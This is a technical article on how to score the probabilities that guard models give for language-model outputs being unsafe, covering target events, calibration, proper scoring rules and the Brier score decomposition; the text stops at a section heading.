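# Evaluating Probability Estimates of Unsafe Outputs from Language Models

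## What does it mean to give a probability that an output is unsafe?

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a newly computed probability distribution. Some of this text, such as a workable recipe for a poison gas or abuse aimed at a real person, breaks the operator's rules. Developers use other software to catch such text, most often a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A guard model can return only a label, or it can return a number between 0 and 1, which developers tend to read as the probability that the response is unsafe.

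A probability that an output is unsafe is harder to check than a verdict of safe or unsafe. If a guard model labels an unsafe recipe as safe, that one case shows the model made a mistake. If it instead gives the recipe a 3% chance of being unsafe, the recipe alone doesn't show that the estimate is wrong, because three in every hundred outputs given 3% should be unsafe. Finding bad probabilities requires a collection of cases and a definition of the event being predicted.

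An output counts as unsafe here when a stated judge, human or automatic, labels it as breaking a stated safety policy. That label is the only thing we can score the probability against. Judges differ, so a probability that fits one judge's labels will be somewhat off for another's. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had two language models label the same responses under the same rubric, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement.

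### Three target events

The simplest case is a finished response. The target event (the exact yes-or-no event to which a probability refers) is that the judge will label this text unsafe. Since the text is fixed, the text and the judge largely determine the label, and the probability expresses the uncertainty of the estimator (whatever produced the number) about that label. A guard model's score for the user's prompt refers to a different event, since a harmful request often gets a harmless refusal.

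When only the prompt is given, the estimate is the probability that the model's next response will be unsafe. That event involves real chance because the model samples its words. Larsen sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models, twenty times each, varying the random seed and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different labels on different runs. Those runs mix four temperatures, which no single deployment would do, but at temperature 1.0 alone, with only five runs per prompt, the share was still 12.6% to 23.6%. One request for copyrighted text produced two refusals, eleven partial answers and seven full ones. The chance of an unsafe next response to that request was therefore around 35% if the policy forbids only full answers, and around 90% if it also forbids partial ones.

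The same event exists for a response that has got only part of the way. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, give the example of a response that begins "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no violation yet, so a detector that looks for text that is already unsafe may pass it, while most of the ways it could go on are bad. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, write the quantity down exactly:

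C = P( J(R) = 1 | x, S )

Here x is the prompt, S is the model's state after the tokens so far, R is the full response it will produce, and J is the judge, which returns 1 for unsafe. Since R comes from a particular model under particular settings, C depends on the model and settings as well as the prompt. For example, changing the temperature changes C.

These two events are easy to confuse. Before the model answers the copyright request, 35% is a good estimate of the probability that its response will be unsafe. Once the model has plainly refused, the probability that this response is unsafe is close to zero, but the earlier estimate was still correct. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for correctness, separating whether a particular response is right from how often the model gets the question right. The two targets have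 different best estimates.

The remaining target event concerns many queries at once: that at least one output, or more than a given share of them, will be unsafe. For an operator with millions of users this may be the event that matters. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability pᵢ that query i elicits the unwanted behaviour, and get the chance of at least one bad output in n queries by multiplying the chances of escape:

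1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose every query has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an unsafe output. A test of 1,000 queries then finds no unsafe outputs about 90% of the time, while a deployment of 100,000 queries produces at least one with probability 99.995%. The model and the kind of traffic are the same in both cases, so a clean test is weak evidence that a much larger deployment will produce no unsafe outputs.

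The formula needs each query's own probability. If a fixed list of 100 prompts has 99 that never produce an unsafe output and one that always does, the average risk is 1%. Using that average in the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one unsafe output from the full list, although one is certain. Jones and colleagues also track the share of queries whose individual probability exceeds some threshold, which distinguishes a few prompts that reliably produce unsafe outputs from a small risk spread across all prompts.

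### Where the numbers come from

Most guard models give their verdict as a token. Just before writing it, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token it could write next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, keep the logits of the two verdict tokens and discard the rest:

p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / ( e^z(unsafe) + e^z(safe) )

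With logits of 2.0 for "unsafe" and 0.5 for "safe", this comes to 0.82. *TWGuard* (2026) instead takes the probability, out of the whole vocabulary, of the verdict token that the guard wrote, and subtracts it from one if that token was "safe". If the guard assigns 0.60 to "safe", 0.30 to "unsafe" and 0.10 to everything else, the first method gives a 33% chance that the response is unsafe and *TWGuard*'s gives 40%.

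In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) use a guard model that compares how likely the words of a response are under the label "unsafe" and under the label "safe", then converts the ratio into a probability. The conversion assumes, as they note, that safe and unsafe cases are equally common. If the words are nine times as likely under "unsafe", the result is 90%. If only one response in a hundred is unsafe, the same ratio gives about 8%.

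A developer can also ask the model for the probability, either by telling it to write down a number or by asking a yes-or-no question and reading the probability it assigns to "Yes". This takes little compute and works without access to the model's internals. It is unclear how this method compares with using token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that contradict one another, and finds that which method looks better can depend on how the measurement is done, even when the answers stay the same. That work is mostly about factual questions, and there is separate evidence on whether models can forecast their own unsafe behaviour.

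A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes text. It is often little more than a weighted sum, followed by a function that maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. Because the model computes the activations anyway, a probe needs little enough extra compute to run on every token, as Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) do in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. But a score between 0 and 1 is not necessarily a probability. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) passed their probe's uncertain cases to a classifier that needs more compute. Because the probe's calibration was imperfect, they chose the cases with scores near the median rather than near 0.5.

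Finally, one can run the model many times on the same prompt, have the judge label each response, and calculate the fraction labeled unsafe. This is the most direct way to estimate the probability that the next response will be unsafe, but also the slowest. It is nearly useless for a risk of 1 in 10,000 without tens of thousands of runs.

Commercial services are vaguer about what they return. OpenAI's moderation service gives each category a score from 0 to 1, which OpenAI describes as the model's "confidence". The filters in Google's *Safety settings* rate the probability that content is unsafe as high, medium, low or negligible, without giving numbers. Liu and colleagues excluded such services from their study, reasoning that the scores could not simply be treated as probabilities.

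### Calibrated and useless, sharp and wrong

Good probability estimates have two qualities, and an estimator can have either without the other. The table shows ten finished responses, the judge's labels, and the probabilities from two invented estimators.

| Response | Judge's label | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsafe | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| 2 | unsafe | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 3 | safe | 0.20 | 0.80 |
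| 4 | safe | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | safe | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 6 | safe | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 7 | safe | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 8 | safe | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 9 | safe | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | safe | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Two of the ten responses are unsafe, so the base rate, the share of unsafe responses in the set, is 20%. Estimator A gives every response a 20% probability of being unsafe. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match the observed frequencies, since exactly 20% of the responses given a probability of 20% are unsafe. But it doesn't help anyone decide which responses to block.

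Estimator B gives both unsafe responses higher numbers than any of the safe ones. Separating unsafe from safe responses in this way is called discrimination, and it is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one unsafe and one safe response in which the unsafe one has the higher number, with ties counting half. B ranks all sixteen pairs correctly and scores 1. A ties on all sixteen and scores 0.5, the same as guessing. But B's numbers are much too high as probabilities. They add up to 7.55, which implies seven or eight unsafe responses out of ten when there are only two, and a developer who blocked everything above 0.5 would block all ten.

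A's fault is more serious than B's. With enough labelled cases, an evaluator can correct B by mapping scores above 0.85 to a high probability and scores below it to a low one. No such mapping can correct A, because it gives every response the same 20% and so doesn't distinguish safe responses from unsafe ones. Even that 20% is accurate only for traffic with a similar rate of unsafe responses, and where the rate is 1%, it is twenty times too high.

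### What counts as the truth

To score an estimator one needs something to compare it with, and researchers use two things that look alike and behave differently.

The first is the binary label, 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. It suits a finished response, but for a next response it reflects only one random sample of what the model might produce. Larsen found that for one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response at temperature 1.0 matched the majority label over repeated runs 90.3% of the time, so roughly one prompt in ten got a label that didn't match the model's usual behaviour.

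The alternative is a Monte Carlo target, which estimates the true probability by sampling many responses from the same starting point, having the judge label each one, and taking the share labeled unsafe. Huang and colleagues use sixteen continuations per partial response. Measured against a reference built from 128 continuations, which is itself a sample, the root mean square error was 0.10 with eight samples, 0.07 with sixteen and 0.03 with sixty-four. Sixteen samples give only a coarse estimate of the low probabilities that safety work often deals with. If a partial response has a true risk of 5%, there is a 44% chance that all sixteen continuations will be safe and the target will be zero.

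A Monte Carlo target also depends on which models write the continuations. Kavumba and colleagues sample four continuations from each of four models, so their target is the average risk across those models, and the model a company runs may be safer or more dangerous than that average. Their judge may also return any score between 0 and 1. The average score is then an expected degree of harmfulness, which is the probability of an unsafe label only if the judge's scores are themselves good probabilities.

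An estimator's score depends on whether its estimates are compared with true frequencies or with binary labels. Yang and colleagues prove that the expected Brier score, which is the mean squared difference, is higher against binary labels by exactly the variance of the outcomes. For the copyright request with a 35% risk, an estimate of 0.35 has zero error against the true frequency, but its expected Brier score against binary labels is 0.35 × 0.65 ≈ 0.23, because every label is 0 or 1. The same estimator could therefore score 0.02 against Monte Carlo targets and 0.20 against labels.

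Probabilities for events over many queries are harder to check, since a whole deployment yields one yes or no. Jones and colleagues therefore generate a large stock of queries and split it into many separate pairs, each with a small test set and a large mock deployment. This gives them many outcomes to compare with their forecasts.

### Why a label is not enough

A probability lets the operator choose the threshold for flagging an output. Alfano and colleagues set theirs so that the probe flags at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set; another operator could pick 1% and accept more misses. This works only if the scores are spread out. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard model that writes out its reasoning before the verdict, and 99.8% of that guard's scores are at 0 or 1, so they work almost like yes-or-no labels. When the limit on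 false alarms is 1%, the guard keeps only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful cases it catches.

A threshold chosen by trial on labelled traffic needs only good ranking, so estimator B would suffice. Calibration matters when the threshold is calculated from how bad each kind of error is. If letting an unsafe response through is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, the break-even point is a probability of 10%, but that threshold is useless if responses scored at 10% are actually unsafe 2% or 40% of the time. How bad each error is must also be judged separately from the probability. Google's guide warns that its filters block on probability and ignore severity, so "The robot punched me" may score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although the second is arguably worse. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes a separate score for severity.

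Doubtful cases can go to a person, or to a slower and better classifier. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when the unsafe probability reaches 0.43, sends it to review when the probability of the most likely class is 0.55 or less, and otherwise lets it through. Setting aside doubtful cases can make decisions on the rest much more accurate. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that a guard model with graded scores had an error rate of 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% on the half it was most confident about. A person or another classifier would still have to handle the other half. OpenAI also warns that policies that rely on its scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the underlying model.

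The sum of the probabilities for a day's responses is the expected number of unsafe ones, so the total can be estimated without labeling any responses. This is the most demanding use of the probabilities because, although random errors in individual estimates largely cancel in the sum, a bias shared by all of them accumulates. If every probability is too high by a tenth of a percentage point, which no one would notice on any single response, the estimated total for a million responses will be too high by a thousand.

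## Which scores reward an honest probability?

To compare two estimators, an evaluator needs a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The evaluator then averages the penalties over many cases. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that such rules often left weather forecasters "hedging" or "playing the system", because finding the forecast that would score well was easier than predicting the weather. Brier wanted a rule under which forecasters would score best by stating what they really thought.

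Developers use a score to train a guard model, tune it and choose between versions of it. If exaggerated probabilities get the best scores, the developers will end up with a guard model that gives exaggerated probabilities, even though the model has no intent to game the score.

### Proper and strictly proper rules

Let p be the true probability that an output is unsafe and q the probability that the estimator states. Let y be 1 if the judge labels the output unsafe and 0 if not. A scoring rule S(q, y) gives a penalty, so lower is better, and the expected penalty is

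p · S(q, 1) + (1 − p) · S(q, 0)

The rule is proper if q = p minimizes the expected penalty for every p. It is strictly proper if q = p is always the only minimizer. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this idea, in 1956. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the general idea back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. The 2007 journal version of their paper has become a standard reference.

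*Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, separates two consequences of the definition of a proper scoring rule. First, a forecaster who believes the probability is p expects the lowest penalty from honestly stating p. Second, if two forecasters predict the same repeated event and only one has the right probability, that one gets the better average score in the long run. The second result, about accuracy, is the useful one for software. Waghmare and Ziegel show that it also holds when the cases differ, since the expected penalty over a varied set of cases is lowest when each stated probability equals the true probability given the information available to the estimator.

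Both results hold only on average. When a response with a 3% risk turns out to be unsafe, an estimate of 90% scores better on it than an estimate of 3%.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score in its modern form is (q − y)². Its expected value is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on q, and the term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. The expected excess loss is the expected penalty for stating q minus the expected penalty for stating p. For the Brier score, it is (q − p)².

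Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for both categories, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern value. In the paper's example, it rained on three of ten occasions and the forecaster scored 0.19. A constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, and a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.44. On the modern scale, these three scores are 0.095, 0.21 and 0.22. Gneiting and Raftery also reverse the sign, so higher scores are better in their paper.

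The log score, which Good proposed in 1952, is −ln q if the output is unsafe and −ln(1 − q) if it is safe. The expected penalty is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope as q changes is

(q − p) / ( q(1 − q) )

The slope of the expected penalty is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above p. The expected penalty is therefore lowest only when q equals p, which makes the log score strictly proper. An estimator that gives an unsafe output a 0 probability of being unsafe receives an infinite penalty.

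There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules, and the statistician Leonard Savage described in 1971 how to build them. Each rule starts with a curve G(p) that bends downwards along its whole length. The tangent to the curve at q gives the penalties for stating a probability q. Its height at p = 1 is the penalty if the output is unsafe, and its height at p = 0 is the penalty if the output is safe. If the true probability of an unsafe output is p, the expected penalty is the tangent's height at p. Each tangent lies above the curve except where it touches it, so the expected penalty is lowest only when q = p.

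For the Brier score, the expected penalty for an honest forecast is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the output is unsafe. At p = 0.2, this curve has height 0.16 and slope 0.6, so its tangent there has height 0.04 at p = 0 and 0.64 at p = 1. These heights equal the Brier penalties for a forecast of 20%, which are 0.2² if the output is safe and 0.8² if it is unsafe.

### Why accuracy and absolute error fail

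Accuracy is the share of cases in which the verdict matches the label, where the verdict is "unsafe" if q is above 0.5 and "safe" otherwise. In Larsen's experiment, the request for copyrighted text had about a 35% chance of a full answer. Any q up to 0.5 gives the verdict "safe" and an expected error rate of about 35%. No other number does better than an honest 0.35, so accuracy is proper. But 0.01 and 0.49 do equally well, so it is not strictly proper, as *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) also notes.

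Accuracy can favour understating the risk over reporting it honestly if the operator moves the threshold. Suppose a request has a 35% chance of producing an unsafe output, and the operator flags everything above 10% while counting both kinds of error equally. An honest estimate of 0.35 leads to a flag, which is wrong 65% of the time, while an estimate of 0.05 leads to no flag, which is wrong only 35% of the time.

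Absolute error, |q − y|, looks like a harmless variant of the Brier score. Its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

This is a straight line in q, so it is lowest at q = 0 when p is below one half and at q = 1 when p is above it. For the copyright request, an honest estimate of 0.35 has an expected absolute error of 0.455, while an estimate of 0 has 0.35. Absolute error is therefore not proper at all. On the ten responses in the earlier table, estimator A, which gave 20% every time, has a mean absolute error of 0.32. An estimator that gave 0 every time would have 0.20, even though two of the ten responses were unsafe. Estimator A has the better Brier score, 0.16 against 0.20.

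The average probability that an estimator gives to the correct label is one minus the mean absolute error, so it also rewards exaggerated certainty over an honest probability. Gneiting and Raftery reject the general version of this measure, the linear score, "despite its intuitive appeal".

If the evaluator knows p exactly, the absolute error |q − p| is lowest when q = p. A Monte Carlo target isn't accurate enough to guarantee this. With sixteen samples and a true risk of 4%, the target is 0 more than half the time. Stating the median target minimizes expected absolute error, so an estimator scores best by stating 0. Under squared error, it scores best by stating the mean target, which is 4%.

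### The Itakura–Saito loss

When probabilities span many orders of magnitude, an evaluator may want a penalty that depends on how many times too high or too low an estimate is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used the Itakura–Saito loss for this reason:

D(p, q) = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The Itakura–Saito loss is r − ln r − 1, where r = p/q, p is the true probability and q is the estimate. Its slope with respect to r is 1 − 1/r, which is negative below r = 1 and positive above it, so the loss has a single minimum of zero, at q = p. Stating 2% for a risk of 1% gives a loss of 0.19, and so does stating two in a million for a risk of one in a million. Wu and Hilton give an extreme case in which the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰. The squared error is a negligible 10⁻²⁰, while the Itakura–Saito loss is about 206.

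The Itakura–Saito loss treats safe and unsafe outputs very differently. If the true risk of an unsafe output is 1% and the estimate is 0.1%, the loss is 6.70. If the true risk is 99% and the estimate is 99.9%, the loss is 0.00004, even though the estimated chance of a safe output is also too low by a factor of ten. The log score gives both mistakes the same excess loss, 0.014. The Itakura–Saito loss is therefore a poor choice for a guard model whose inputs include many plainly unsafe responses.

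It can also handle binary labels, at least on paper. Drop the terms that don't contain q, put the label y in place of p, and the score is

y/q + ln q

The score's expected value is p/q + ln q, with slope (q − p)/q², so it is strictly proper whenever p is above zero. But if no unsafe case turns up, the score is ln q, which falls without limit as q approaches zero.

Suppose the true risk is 0.001 and the test has 1,000 responses. There is a 37% chance that none of them is unsafe. If none is, an estimate of 0.001 gets an average penalty of −6.9, an estimate of one in a million gets −13.8, and an estimate of one in a trillion gets −27.6. If exactly one response is unsafe, the one-in-a-trillion estimate gets an average penalty of about a billion. Because the rule is proper, the large penalties outweigh the rewards in expectation, but the one-in-a-trillion estimate would still score best by a wide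 margin in more than a third of such tests.

When every output is safe, any proper scoring rule gives its best score to an estimate of zero, but the size of the gain depends on the rule. Lowering the estimate from 0.001 to 0 improves the Brier score by a millionth and the log score by a thousandth. The Itakura–Saito loss suits cases where the evaluator knows the true probabilities or has sampled them heavily, but it is undefined when the estimate q is 0.

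Squared error in log space, (ln q − ln p)², also depends only on the ratio of q to p, and it has the advantage of penalizing a tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate equally. Wu and Hilton report it alongside their main results and acknowledge that it is not proper. It can't be used with binary labels, because ln 0 is undefined. It can also favor the wrong estimate when p is uncertain. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.0001. The chance that the next output is unsafe is the average, 0.00505. Expected squared log error is lowest at 0.001, the midpoint on the log scale, which is about a fifth of the correct value, whereas expected Itakura–Saito loss is lowest at 0.00505.

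### The same two estimates under three rules

Suppose the true probability of an unsafe output is 0.001. One estimator, High, gives 0.01 and another, Low, gives 0.0001, so each is wrong by a factor of ten. A million responses will include about 1,000 unsafe ones, whereas High's estimate implies 10,000 and Low's implies 100.

The excess under the Brier score is (q − p)², and the Itakura–Saito loss is already zero at q = p. For the log score the excess is

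p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

which comes to −0.0023 + 0.0090 for High and 0.0023 − 0.0009 for Low.

| Rule | Expected excess, High (0.01) | Expected excess, Low (0.0001) | Better estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.000081 | 0.00000081 | Low, by a factor of 100 |
| Log (natural units) | 0.0067 | 0.0014 | Low, by a factor of 4.8 |
| Itakura–Saito | 1.40 | 6.70 | High, by a factor of 4.8 |

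All three rules are strictly proper, and under any of them an estimator that gave 0.001 would rank above both High and Low. But the rules don't all rank High and Low in the same order. More data won't remove this difference, because the scores are already expected values. Waghmare and Ziegel note more generally that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, and conclude that the rule has to fit the application.

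It is no accident that 4.8 appears twice. When p and q are both small, the excess under the log score is very nearly

p · ( q/p − ln(q/p) − 1 )

This is the Itakura–Saito formula with p and q swapped, multiplied by p. Because of the swap, the log score penalizes overestimates more than underestimates, while Itakura–Saito does the reverse. The factor p makes the riskiest prompts dominate when the evaluator averages the log score over many prompts. Understating a 1% risk tenfold adds a penalty of 0.014, while understating a risk of 1 in 100,000 tenfold adds only 0.000014. Under Itakura–Saito, the penalty is 6.70 in both cases. Wu and Hilton chose Itakura–Saito partly to keep the most probable events from dominating the result.

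### A proper rule is a bundle of decisions

The disagreement is easier to understand if we consider how people use the probabilities. Suppose an operator flags an output whenever its probability p of being unsafe exceeds a threshold c. Let the loss be c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a missed unsafe output. The expected loss is then c(1 − p) for flagging the output and (1 − c)p for letting it through. Flagging has the lower expected loss exactly when p is greater than c, so c is the right threshold for these losses.

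An operator who relies on q instead of p makes the wrong decision only if the threshold c lies between them. The operator's expected loss is then higher by |p − c|, the difference in expected loss between the two options.

Now add up these extra costs over all thresholds, giving each threshold a weight w(c):

excess = ∫ |p − c| · w(c) dc, for c between p and q

Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, every proper rule for a yes-or-no event has this form. The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds carries some weight. Accuracy puts all its weight on the threshold 0.5, so it scores 0.01 and 0.49 the same. Buja and colleagues used Schervish's result to design scoring rules by choosing the weights first.

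The weights follow from the proofs above, because the slope of the expected penalty is always (q − p) · w(q). For the Brier score the slope is 2(q − p), so the weight is 2 at every threshold c. The log score has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), and the Itakura–Saito loss has weight 1/c². In Savage's picture, the weight is how sharply the hill bends at c.

| Threshold c | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Brier weight | Log weight | Itakura–Saito weight |
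|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 2 | 101 | 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 2 | 10,001 | 100,000,000 |

If operators use High, those with thresholds between 0.001 and 0.01 will flag outputs that they should let through. If they use Low, those with thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.001 will let through outputs that they should flag. High's range is ten times as wide, and the typical gap |p − c| within it is ten times as large. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, so High's error counts a hundred times as much as Low's. The Itakura–Saito loss gives the lower range so much more weight that Low's error counts more.

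The choice between the log score and the Itakura–Saito loss depends on whether the operator fixes the penalty for a miss or for a false alarm. Both can give equal weight to every tenfold range of thresholds. If the penalty for a miss is always 1 and the penalty for a false alarm shrinks as the threshold falls, the total penalty is exactly the log score. If the penalty for a false alarm is always 1 and the penalty for a miss grows as the threshold falls, the total is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss.

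For an operator who considers a miss as bad as 199 false alarms, the right threshold for flagging an output is 0.005. Relying on High makes this operator flag outputs needlessly, which adds a loss equal to 0.8 false alarms per output. For an operator who considers a miss as bad as 1,999 false alarms, the threshold is 0.0005, and relying on Low adds a loss equal to 1.0 false alarms per output. Measured in false alarms, the two mistakes are about equally serious. The gap is hundredfold under the Brier score partly because the score scales the weights of a miss and a false alarm to always add up to 1, so a false alarm counts for almost nothing at low thresholds.

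### Choosing a rule when unsafe outputs are rare

The usual criticism of the Brier score is that it barely penalizes errors in small probabilities. Stating 0 for a risk of 1 in 1,000 worsens the expected score by only one in a million, even though 0 means "never" and the operator of a large service would see such outputs every day. Only 1% of the Brier score's weight falls on decision thresholds below 1%, so if all of an operator's thresholds are in that range, 99% of the weight goes to decisions the operator will never face.

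Defenders of the Brier score can reply that these errors don't matter to many operators. Someone who flags at 10% does the same thing whether the estimate is 0, 0.001 or 0.01, so a score that heavily penalized the difference would be misleading. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* that an error of a given size adds its square to the expected score, whatever the true probability. Even when scores are small, the Brier score can still rank estimators if the evaluator compares them on the same cases. A low score by itself means little when unsafe outputs are rare, since always estimating 0 scores 0.001 if one output in a thousand is unsafe. The Brier score for a single case is also never more than 1, so it needs no special treatment for an estimator that outputs exact zeros and ones.

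That reply works for a guard with a moderate threshold, but not for an operator who must act on a risk of 1 in 1,000 because the output would be so harmful, or who wants to add up small risks over a large deployment.

The log score puts far more weight on low thresholds and still works with ordinary labels, which makes it the natural choice when the evaluator has one label per output and small probabilities matter. However, Buja and colleagues observe that log loss relies heavily on extreme probability estimates, and one unsafe output with a stated probability of zero makes the average infinite. Evaluators usually avoid this by raising zeros to a small floor, but the score then depends on the floor. An unsafe output with a stated probability of zero receives a loss of 6.9 with a floor of 0.001 and 13.8 with a floor of one in a million. The score stays proper, but it no longer distinguishes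 between estimates below the floor. A wrong label on an output with a confident estimate can similarly inflate the average.

The Itakura–Saito loss is the strongest candidate for comparing methods that estimate very small probabilities, provided that good reference values exist. It penalises the same relative error equally whether the risk is one in a million or one in a thousand. It also penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which suits an operator who considers a missed warning worse than a false alarm. An operator with few staff to review flagged outputs may prefer a score that penalises overestimates more.

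An operator who knows the threshold can compute the loss at that threshold directly instead of using a standard scoring rule. This measures the loss the operator will incur, but it checks only whether each estimate is on the correct side of the threshold, so it is proper without being strictly proper. Buja and colleagues suggest a compromise that uses smooth weights concentrated around the threshold, and they work out an example for a 25% threshold. The same could be done for 0.1%, though a test would need many unsafe cases for the score to be informative.

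When the threshold is unknown or several operators will use the same estimator, plotting the loss at every threshold helps. If one estimator has the lower loss throughout, it scores better under every proper rule. If the curves cross, as they do for High and Low, the evaluator has to say which decisions matter, preferably before seeing which estimator that choice favours. Rescaling a proper rule can also make it improper. Gneiting and Raftery warn that this generally happens with skill scores, which divide by a baseline's score.

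## What do calibration error and ranking measures leave out?

A poor Brier score can have two causes. The stated probabilities may be on the wrong scale, which a developer can correct afterwards, or the estimator may be bad at telling unsafe outputs from safe ones, which rescaling cannot fix. Murphy (1973) showed how to separate these causes in weather forecasts in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*. Evaluations of guard models more often report a measure of calibration or a measure of ranking, and neither detects the errors that the other measures.

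### Murphy's split of the Brier score

Put all outputs with the same stated probability into one group. In group k, let qₖ be the stated probability, nₖ the number of outputs and oₖ the share of them that are unsafe. Let ō be the base rate in the whole set. The average penalty in the group is

oₖ(1 − qₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)qₖ² = (qₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

This is the algebra that showed the Brier score to be proper, with the observed frequency in place of the true probability. The labels in the whole set have variance ō(1 − ō), which equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between the groups:

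ō(1 − ō) = average of oₖ(1 − oₖ) + average of (oₖ − ō)²

Each average weights a group by its size nₖ. Solving for the average of oₖ(1 − oₖ) and substituting it into the average penalty gives Murphy's result:

Brier score = average of (qₖ − oₖ)² − average of (oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The average of (qₖ − oₖ)² is the calibration error. Meteorologists call it "reliability", even though a lower value is better. The average of (oₖ − ō)² is the resolution, which is large when the groups have very different shares of unsafe outputs. The uncertainty, ō(1 − ō), depends only on the test set, so it is the same for every estimator tested on it.

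Suppose an estimator gives 100 outputs one of three probabilities:

| Stated probability | Outputs | Unsafe | Observed frequency | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.0015 | 0.0135 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.0180 | 0.0320 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.0240 | 0.0460 |

The uncertainty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the Brier score is 0.024 − 0.046 + 0.16 = 0.138. Three quarters of the calibration error comes from the 20 outputs with a stated probability of 90%, of which only 60% are unsafe.

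Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to get the same numbers. Replacing each stated probability with the observed frequency in its group lowers the Brier score from 0.138 to 0.114, and this drop of 0.024 is the calibration error. Always stating the base rate of 20% scores 0.160, and the difference between 0.160 and 0.114 is the resolution. The estimator is therefore 0.022 better than always stating the base rate, and would be 0.046 better after recalibration.

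Other scores can be split in the same way. In the example, the log score is 0.448, which is the calibration error (0.082) minus the resolution (0.134) plus the uncertainty (0.500). The weather-forecasting researchers Zhu and Ebert stress that statistical correction can remove calibration error but cannot improve resolution.

The split also explains the Brier scores of the two estimators from the earlier table of ten responses. Estimator A, which gave every response 20%, has zero calibration error and zero resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.16. Estimator B, which ranked the responses perfectly but gave probabilities that were much too high, has the largest possible resolution, 0.16, and a calibration error of 0.41. Its Brier score is 0.41, far worse than A's, even though B is the estimator worth keeping.

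A low Brier score is therefore weak evidence of good calibration. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) derives guaranteed upper limits on the Brier scores of fine-tuned guard models and presents them as guarantees of calibration. Such a limit also applies to the calibration error, because the rest of the Brier score, the average of oₖ(1 − oₖ), can't be negative. But it is a loose limit on that error, since a value of 0.15 would allow stated probabilities that are typically wrong by almost 39 percentage points.

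Estimator B's perfect resolution may reflect its small groups, which contained only one or two responses each. An estimator that gave ten different random numbers to ten responses would also have a resolution of 0.16, because each group would hold a single response and every observed frequency would be 0 or 1. Guard models rarely give exactly the same probability twice, so evaluators usually group similar probabilities into bins.

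Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008) showed in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that Murphy's three terms no longer add up to the Brier score when forecasts are binned, because the probabilities inside a bin vary and may carry information about the outcomes. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the three terms added up to as much as 25% more. Calibration error and resolution were both zero with one bin and grew as the number of bins increased, so a published figure for either means little unless the evaluator also reports the bins.

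### What the expected calibration error misses

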